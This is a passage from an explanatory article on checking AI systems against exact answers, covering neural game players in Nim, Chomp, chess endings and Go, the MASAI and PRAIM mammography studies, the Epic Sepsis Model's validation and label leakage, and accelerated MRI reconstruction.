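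The search can fail when the policy network strongly favors a losing move. In the opening position with five heaps, the network gives the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But if the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the nim-sum is 11, and the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The network instead gives a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. In 4,194,304 simulations, the search tried the winning move about nine times (0.00021%), including just once in the first 65,536.

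The value network correctly rated taking eight as a very bad move, but it also gave low ratings to the other moves the policy favoured. If it misjudged the position after the winning move in the same way, nothing would have led the search back to that move.

More search does help when the policy is less certain. In a six-heap position, the policy network's four most probable moves all lose, but the top one has a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move received 0.29% of the first 1,024 simulations, 53.7% of 65,536 and 99.1% of about four million.

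In the seven-heap opening, the policy network spreads its probability almost evenly over all 49 moves, and the value network rates every resulting position as roughly even. Four million simulations did not single out a winning move. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine as one of three winning moves, but by the nim-sum the right number is three. The other two moves they list do win, and the search gave each about 1% of its simulations.)

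### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds an optimal move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion may play well in only a small share of those positions, as long as it can keep the game within that share.

An extreme example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so the first player is certain to take the last one. Memorising one move is therefore enough to be a champion. An expert must also know what to do if the heap of two is still there but some of the single counters are gone. The right move is then to take two if the number of single counters is even and one if it is odd, which requires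 computing the parity of up to 100 heaps.

KataGo is not even a champion by this definition, since the ring-building adversary beats it. The distinction is still useful for programs that do well from the usual starting position, because those results are weak evidence of how well they play in unusual positions.

### Is the program simply too small?

A bigger program might have managed seven heaps. The network was small, with one shared layer of 128 memory units that processed the board symbol by symbol, and the program ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move. A lookup table with 645,120 entries could play seven-heap Nim perfectly. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every design and were not trying to prove the task impossible.

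Two controlled experiments used five heaps. In the first, a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position replaced the network, and the rest of the training stayed the same. The table's policy reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. Self-play had therefore produced usable examples, but the network learned poorly from them.

In the second experiment, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player who runs out of counters loses, so the best strategy is to take one at a time. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the software and the way it represents the board were sound. It is weaker evidence that parity is the obstacle, because "take one" is a much easier strategy in other respects too.

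A large network can also make parity errors. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero with a far larger network. Its policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value network identified the winning move, and the search corrected the policy's mistake after examining only a few positions.

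The small network and budget probably explain why the program broke down at seven heaps instead of, say, ten, but not why it learned one strategy in ten rounds and failed to learn the other properly in 500.

### Showing the network two positions

In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) proposed a remedy that avoids calculating the nim-sum of the whole board. The network takes as input both the current position and the one before the opponent's last move. If the nim-sum was zero before that move, a player can return it to zero by looking only at what changed.

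For example, after the first player takes the heap of nine, the heaps are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a nim-sum of zero. Suppose the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, this changes 101 to 010, flipping all three digits. The reply must flip the same three digits in some heap and make it smaller. Taking the whole heap of seven does this, since 111 becomes 000. The remaining heaps of 1, 3 and 2 again have a nim-sum of zero.

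Riis tested this on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples. A network that saw only the current position found a restoring move about 8% of the time, close to chance. With two positions, accuracy levelled off at about 54% for a while and then rose to nearly 100%.

Although the improvement is impressive, it does not show that self-play would discover the rule, because the network learned from examples labelled with the correct replies. In each example, a perfect player had left a nim-sum of zero and a random move had followed. The rule also only preserves a win. If the nim-sum was not zero before the opponent's move, copying the change doesn't make it zero, so the player must still examine the whole board. In Zhou and Riis's terms, the rule helps a champion more than an expert.

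Riis also proved that a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size when given only the current position. He sketches an argument that adding a search of reasonable length does not change this. The proof applies to boards that grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out a network that plays perfectly with seven heaps.

### Chomp and Connect Four

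*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) repeated the test on Connect Four and Chomp, two other games that have exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. A player removes a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left square loses.

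Chomp and Nim are both impartial games, which means the two players always have the same moves available. By a classical theorem, every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a Nim heap of some size, and the player to move loses if that size is zero. No simple formula like the nim-sum gives this size for Chomp, so the solver has to compute it from all the positions that can follow.

On square boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the self-taught program used this strategy and played perfectly. On 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, where the row and column would be unequal, it got the first move wrong in all 120 games.

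Kong and colleagues tried two remedies: showing the network the last three positions, as Riis had suggested, and adding the solver's best moves to the training examples.

| Game | Training | Correct moves in full games | Flawless games out of 60 | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | self-play | 61% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | self-play, three positions | 48% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
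| Chomp, 9 × 10 | self-play and solver's moves | 95% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | self-play | 47% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | self-play, three positions | 46% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | self-play and solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | self-play | 79% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | self-play and solver's moves | 85% | 0 | 43 of 56 |

Extra positions did not help in Chomp. A move in Nim changes one number, but a move in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, and no rule is known for answering such a change locally.

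The solver's moves helped a lot, but they are available only if the game has already been solved. On the 10 × 11 board, the program played 60 flawless games but still chose a wrong move in 6 of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play never leads to many of these positions, so the program gets little practice with them.

The Connect Four figures may overstate how bad the play was, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones. A move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as wrong, although it does not change the result. Training was also short, with only 10 rounds of 700 games for Chomp and 20 for Connect Four, so longer training might have removed some mistakes.

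The study also measured how often self-play results mislabel positions. In games between copies of the self-taught Connect Four program, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver classified as lost. A value network trained on such games would learn from the wrong label in each of these cases.

### Chess endings

Nobody has solved chess, but endgame tablebases list the result and the best moves for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), Sadmine, Husna and Müller used these tablebases to test two of the strongest chess programs on 17 kinds of ending with three, four or five pieces. They sampled 1% of the five-piece positions.

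Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela Chess Zero made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. The comparison is a little uneven because Leela's network proposes moves, while Stockfish's network scores positions and normally relies on a deep search.

These averages hide big differences between endings. With only a queen, rook, bishop or knight against a bare king, both programs made mistakes in less than 1% of positions. The highest error rates were in these endings:

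| Pieces besides the kings | Result with perfect play | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | draw | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | win | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| Rook against pawn | draw | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | draw | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Mistakes can also cluster within an ending. When White had a queen and a rook against a pawn and could win, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes came in positions where the pawn was under attack. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture such a pawn. Stockfish's error rate in these positions was only about 0.4%, too low to count as a blind spot in the strict sense, but roughly five times as high as when the pawn was safe.

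Sadmine and colleagues then let both programs search 400 positions per move in four of the harder sets. Mistakes fell sharply, and the gap between the programs narrowed. An earlier study of Leela alone, *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), reports that in 1,579,833 positions with a queen against a rook, a strong network made 4,011 mistakes without search and 46 with 400 simulations. In 4.7 million positions with a pawn on each side, search reduced the mistakes from 20,884 to 423. It eliminated all the mistakes in three-piece endings.

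A small search occasionally replaces a good move with a worse one. In one pawn ending, the policy network rated the winning move slightly higher, but the value network gave a slightly higher rating to the position after a drawing move. Leela switched to the drawing move and kept choosing it up to 1,600 simulations. From about 2,700 simulations on, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela played the winning move. Haque and colleagues found that deeper search eventually corrected such errors in the endings they analysed. Deeper search does not always work with more pieces on the board. Zhou and Riis describe a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions.

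In the same study, Haque and colleagues sorted positions by the number of moves left until the end of the game, and found that the network made more mistakes at distances with few positions. This fits the idea that networks are weak where training examples are scarce, but the researchers counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

These numbers do not describe today's best chess programs. Sadmine and colleagues set Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 to an Elo rating of 2,850, the highest setting Stockfish offered. Zhou and Riis give a rating of 3,555 for the older Stockfish 14 at full strength. A program can also look up the right move in a tablebase instead of relying on its network. The test is mainly useful for showing what the networks had learned, but it weights every legal position equally, including many that would hardly ever occur in a game.

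### KataGo against an exact solver

Exact solvers for full-size Go exist only for special endgames. When safe stones divide the board into separate regions, a solver can analyse each region alone and combine the results. The winner depends on all the regions together, just as the winner in Nim depends on all the heaps. When the margin is half a point, one small misjudgment can change who wins.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 Go endgame problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58.2% of the problems without search and 73.6% with 100 visits, averaged over five runs. A much weaker network found one in 40% without search, 43.6% with 100 visits, and still only about 60% with 102,400 visits.

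The problems are hard because most have one or two winning moves. The researchers also used the solver to continue perfect play from nine slightly modified problems, which gave 126 positions. Many of these had between 4 and 10 winning moves, and the strong network found a winning move in 94.3% of them without search and in 98.3% with 100 visits.

KataGo then played against the solver from these positions, with 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of the games. The lower figure is expected, since one mistake is enough to lose. A program that plays 98% of its moves correctly has only about a 90% chance of playing five in a row correctly. The 126 positions are successive stages of only nine problems, so the result is not a reliable estimate of how often KataGo keeps a win in endgames generally.

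The score also depends on which moves count as correct. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics behind the solver, can often identify a move that improves the position more than any other. In 345 positions from another set, KataGo with 100 visits always found a move that preserved the result, but it found the most valuable move only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and does not learn small differences between moves.

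As the number of visits doubled repeatedly from 100 to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then began to fall. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo found one of them at 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in longer searches. KataGo also gave losing moves a high chance of winning, so more visits did not help it distinguish them from winning moves.

In another problem, KataGo never chose the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, although White could force a win. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of its search went into a losing move to which its policy network had initially assigned a low probability.

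## Two medical tools in use: mammogram reading and sepsis warnings

No program can check a diagnosis the way a solver can check every move in a solved game. A doctor may learn only months after a scan that the patient had a tumour, so errors in medical software can go unnoticed for years unless someone designs a test that exposes them.

Researchers in Sweden ran a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women to test software that helps radiologists read mammograms. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for hospital records, released a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent test.

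### A score that decides how many radiologists look

Screening programmes X-ray the breasts of women who have no symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, because one alone is more likely to overlook a tumour. Most mammograms show no sign of cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. Many programmes are short of radiologists.

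In the Swedish trial, called MASAI, a neural network called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and from 8 upwards the program also marked suspicious spots in the images. The program never cleared a woman by itself, but if it scored an examination with a tumour below 10, only one radiologist read it.

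### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with the software or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read them without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, even in ways nobody measured. The raw counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the *Lancet*'s press release.

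| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the following two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the software found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Standard screening uses two readings per woman, or 200 per 100 women. A 44% reduction leaves 112, so about one woman in eight still had two readers.

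The software hardly changed how often clinics recalled women for more tests. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, clinics recalled 2.2% of the software group and 2.0% of the other group. False alarms made up 1.5% of examinations in both groups.

### What cancers between screenings reveal

If the clinic recalls a woman, further tests soon reveal any false alarm. If her mammogram looks normal, she has no further tests, so nobody knows whether she has a tumour. Researchers therefore wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. These cancers are common, and they are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers at screening between 2011 and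 2016, although two radiologists read every mammogram.

Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists saw nothing suspicious even in hindsight. The tumour may have been invisible or not yet present. Conversely, a slow-growing tumour that radiologists overlook may only be found at the next screening, so it never counts as an interval cancer. The number of interval cancers is therefore a poor measure of how many tumours radiologists missed, but it is a good way to compare two reading methods in similar groups of women.

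In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show a decrease. The press release nevertheless claims a 12% reduction, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes as non-significant.

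The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it does not mean that the software prevented many interval cancers. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Setting aside chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have come to light at a later screening, or never.

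Overdiagnosis means finding a tumour that would never have caused harm, and it leads to needless treatment. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women if the software only led to earlier diagnoses.

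### The German programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists could decide for each examination whether to use a program called Vara MG. Two radiologists read every mammogram either way.

The program tagged 57% of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, an alert highlighted the area the program had flagged and prompted a second look.

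When at least one radiologist used the program, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. These figures are adjusted. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with the program, at 44.5 compared with 38.4.

Radiologists chose when to use the program, and their choices were not random. The program had tagged 59% of examinations as normal in the group where it was used but only 53% in the control group, so the control group had a larger share of suspicious examinations. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for this and for differences between the teams of radiologists. To check the correction, they ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%, although the margin of error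 was about 10 percentage points either way. The correction looks sound, though a randomised trial would have avoided the need for it.

About 60% of the additional cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. The trials used different programs and reading rules, so we can't tell from them why their results differed.

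### Tumours that the software misses

Radiologists also read the examinations that the program tagged "normal", so PRAIM could count some of the program's misses. Of these 262,055 examinations, 45 led to a cancer diagnosis, or about 1 in 5,800. The real number of misses is higher, because this count leaves out tumours that the radiologists also overlooked.

The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first judged the images unsuspicious. The program and the radiologists therefore miss partly different tumours, which helps explain why they find more together than radiologists alone. The researchers also calculated that if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and there would be 15% fewer recalls.

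The software is worse at flagging interval cancers than cancers found at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the proportion stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist.

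The update therefore helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding. If most of the remaining interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram, as the Swiss results suggest, more training on the same kind of image will not reveal them.

### When radiologists follow the software

A wrong suggestion can also make a radiologist's reading less accurate. A radiologist who has seen thousands of correct "normal" tags may stop looking carefully at the next mammogram tagged "normal". A laboratory experiment can measure this over-reliance directly by showing radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions. A screening programme cannot do that to its patients, so its figures provide only indirect evidence of over-reliance.

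In PRAIM, radiologists using the program spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. The tag is meant partly to save time on easy cases, but those would probably take less time anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the tag's effect on reading time is unknown.

The program also tagged the control group's examinations but did not show those radiologists the result, so the two groups can be compared on cancers found despite a "normal" tag. Radiologists found 20 such cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the group that used the program (1.3 per 10,000), and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). Radiologists who saw the tag may have overlooked some tumours because of it. But they sent just as large a share of tagged examinations to a joint review (about 5%) and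 recalled slightly more of the women, which suggests they were not careless. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference could also be largely due to chance.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, or 48%. Some of the rejected alerts may have been right, in which case the cancers would have appeared later.

MASAI's count of interval cancers would reflect harm from over-reliance on the software, since a tumour that a radiologist dismissed because of a low score could surface within two years. The trial's results make it unlikely that over-reliance caused large overall harm among its radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced readers might defer to the software more often.

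### How the Epic Sepsis Model scores a patient

Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Antibiotics and fluids work best when they come early, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's electronic record and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input x by a learned weight b, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

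risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

"Penalised" means that training discourages large weights, so an input gets a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough. The inputs include doctors' actions, such as prescribing antibiotics.

Suppose the sum for some patient is −3.5, which corresponds to a risk of 2.9%. A doctor then suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, and the order adds 1.5 to the sum. The risk rises to 11.9%. If the score is the risk as a percentage, it has jumped from 3 to 12. The University of Michigan's hospitals set the alarm to go off at 6, so the doctor would now receive an alarm, although the patient's condition has not changed. (The weights in this example are invented.)

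The training data had a related problem. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so Epic used a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one to be predicted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases by their billing codes and treated the time a clinician intervened as the start of the illness. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may have no such code. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is easier than predicting sepsis itself and less useful to doctors.

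### The first independent test

External validation means testing a model on data from outside the places where its developer built it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis model this way on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. They identified sepsis by public health criteria, or by diagnostic codes together with signs of inflammation and organ failure, rather than by billing codes alone.

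The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, so a patient with sepsis had a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time. Fierce Healthcare reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from Epic's own documents and other reports the company contributed to. The model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

Doctors had noticed many of these cases without an alarm. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got antibiotics in time. An alarm could have most helped the 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time.

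### How many alarms are false

At Michigan's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so it flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of hospital stays. Of 10,000 patients, about 700 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 231 of them. It would also flag 1,581 of the 9,300 patients without sepsis, so about 87% of its 1,812 alarms would be false.

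The proportion depends heavily on how common the illness is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the numbers for 10,000 patients would be:

| Patients with sepsis | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 96% |
| 7% | 231 | 1,581 | 87% |
| 20% | 660 | 1,360 | 67% |

In the middle row, random alarms would be right for 7% of patients, while the model's alarms are right for about 13% (12% in the actual data), so they carry some information. But staff must examine eight patients to find one case, and people who get many false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

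Breast cancer is much rarer than sepsis. About 0.8% of the women in MASAI's software group had a cancer diagnosis at screening or in the following two years. Even so, about 30% of recalls led to a diagnosis, because a specificity of 98.5% meant only about 800 false alarms. A specificity of 83% would have meant nearly 9,000.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the Michigan researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. It also said the researchers had used a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that attending physicians and nurses should use a higher one to get fewer false alarms. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula and its inputs.

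It is true that a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on it. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Tuning is a stronger defence, because hospitals differ a lot. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, also with a threshold of 6. The alarm went off in 4.9% of visits and specificity was 95.3%, but the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis,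 more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to find out how much this kind of distribution shift matters there.

Singh thought the two sides had measured different things because they disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

### Alarms after the doctor has noticed

Kamran and colleagues examined how much the timing of the scores matters. For each of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they took the highest score the model had produced before a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier. In the strictest test, they ignored every score after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders can mean the doctor already suspects sepsis.

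| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first order came before the patient met the criteria, so a test that includes every score up to that point still includes many from after the doctor began to suspect sepsis. The AUC fell most (to 0.53) when the researchers left out scores from after a blood culture order, which doctors often place because they strongly suspect sepsis. It hardly fell when they left out scores from after an order for fluids (0.61).

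Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. The model's inputs include information that exists only because someone has already recognised the illness. The model then looks accurate in a study of old records, but the doctor learns nothing new from its alarm.

The drop could also have a cause other than leakage, because less information of every kind is available early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the time of the first suspicious order, and 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's larger drop supports the leakage explanation, but the comparison model's AUC fell by 0.09 without using any orders.

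Using each patient's highest score may have added to the drop in both models. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, enough time for about 15 scores. Half of the patients without sepsis stayed for at least 86 hours, enough time for about 258. A patient with more scores is more likely to have an unusually high one by chance, which could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model has some predictive value.

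### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold separately in each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

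| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 when the researchers ran it on the same patients. The new version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted just the scores from before an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system. Epic's own AUC figures, 0.83 to 0.86, agree with the independent ones this time.

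False alarms remain a problem, because staff must evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours. Following Epic's advice, the researchers also discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases from the test (last row of the table). In practice, those patients would have had no reliable score before the illness began.

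The labels also still depend on doctors' decisions. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so untreated sepsis does not appear in the data. The new version was triggering real alarms during the test, and an alarm could lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. That would make the new version look better than it is and tilt the comparison against the old version, which was running silently. The researchers think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

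As of August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, by Epic's count. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What could explain the contrast

The mammogram software has an advantage because its input, the image, exists before a radiologist has formed an opinion about it and so cannot contain the radiologist's suspicion. The sepsis model keeps reading a hospital record while doctors add entries that result from their suspicions.

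Mammogram reading also has better labels than sepsis prediction. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the tumours that screening missed, while experts still argue over the definition of sepsis. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, whereas Epic built its first sepsis model with data from three health organisations.

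Some of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. MASAI's specificity of 98.5% is for radiologists working with the software, who filtered out many of its false alarms before any woman heard of them. The sepsis model's 83% is for the model alone. Doctors filter its alarms too, but the evaluations did not measure how patients fared as a result. Kamran and colleagues cite one study of what doctors did, in which Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when hospitals used the model.

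The studies cannot show how much each of these differences matters, because the two tools differ in all of them at once. Sepsis may also be harder to predict, since it can develop within hours in patients who are already very ill. Comparing the two versions of the sepsis model does not separate these effects either, because Epic changed the type of model, responded to criticism of its methods and added local tuning in the same update.

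The two ways of testing also detect different errors. External validation is relatively cheap because it uses existing records, and any hospital with enough patients can repeat it. If someone had done it before 2018, it could have revealed the first version's problems before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. But external validation provides little evidence about whether people will act on an alarm, ignore it or rely on it too much.

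A randomised trial includes all of these reactions in its result, but only for the software, equipment and staff it tested. MASAI used one program and one type of mammography machine in one country. Even a trial as large as MASAI can miss a rare blind spot. If a certain kind of mammogram occurs once in 5,000 examinations, about 11 women in the software group would have one. If the software caused radiologists to miss a tumour in every one of them, there could be 11 more interval cancers, a difference the trial could not distinguish from chance.

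## MRI scans rebuilt from too few measurements

Hospitals often use neural networks to shorten MRI scans. The scanner takes fewer measurements than an exact image requires, and the network fills in the rest from patterns it learned from earlier scans. Unlike the mammogram software, which reads a finished X-ray, the network helps make the image, so a radiologist may mistake one of its errors for part of the patient's body.

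### Why many images fit the same data

An MRI scanner measures how strongly different wave patterns are present in the image, one line of measurements at a time. Broad waves give the large shapes and narrow waves the fine detail. From a complete set of lines, a computer can calculate the image directly. The hardware fixes the rate at which a scanner records lines, as Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, so the main way to shorten a scan is to record fewer of them. A scan with fourfold acceleration, or 4×, records a quarter of the lines. In symbols, the scanner returns

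y = Ax

where x is the list of the image's pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and the matrix A describes how one produces the other. (Real measurements also contain noise.) Working backwards from y to x is an inverse problem.

An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. At 4×, a scanner with a single receiver coil supplies 16,384 equations for them, so the image can vary in 49,152 independent ways without changing the data. If v is one of these invisible patterns, then Av = 0, and the images x and x + v produce the same data y. The invisible patterns form the kernel of A. Modern scanners have several coils in different positions, which supply some of the missing information. At high acceleration, however, some patterns affect the signals too weakly to be distinguished from noise.

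An older method, compressed sensing, assumes that a real image consists of a few simple building blocks, and looks for an image that fits the data using few of them. A network instead learns from complete scans what images look like. Researchers delete lines of measurements from such a scan, let the network reconstruct the image, and adjust its weights to bring the result closer to the original.

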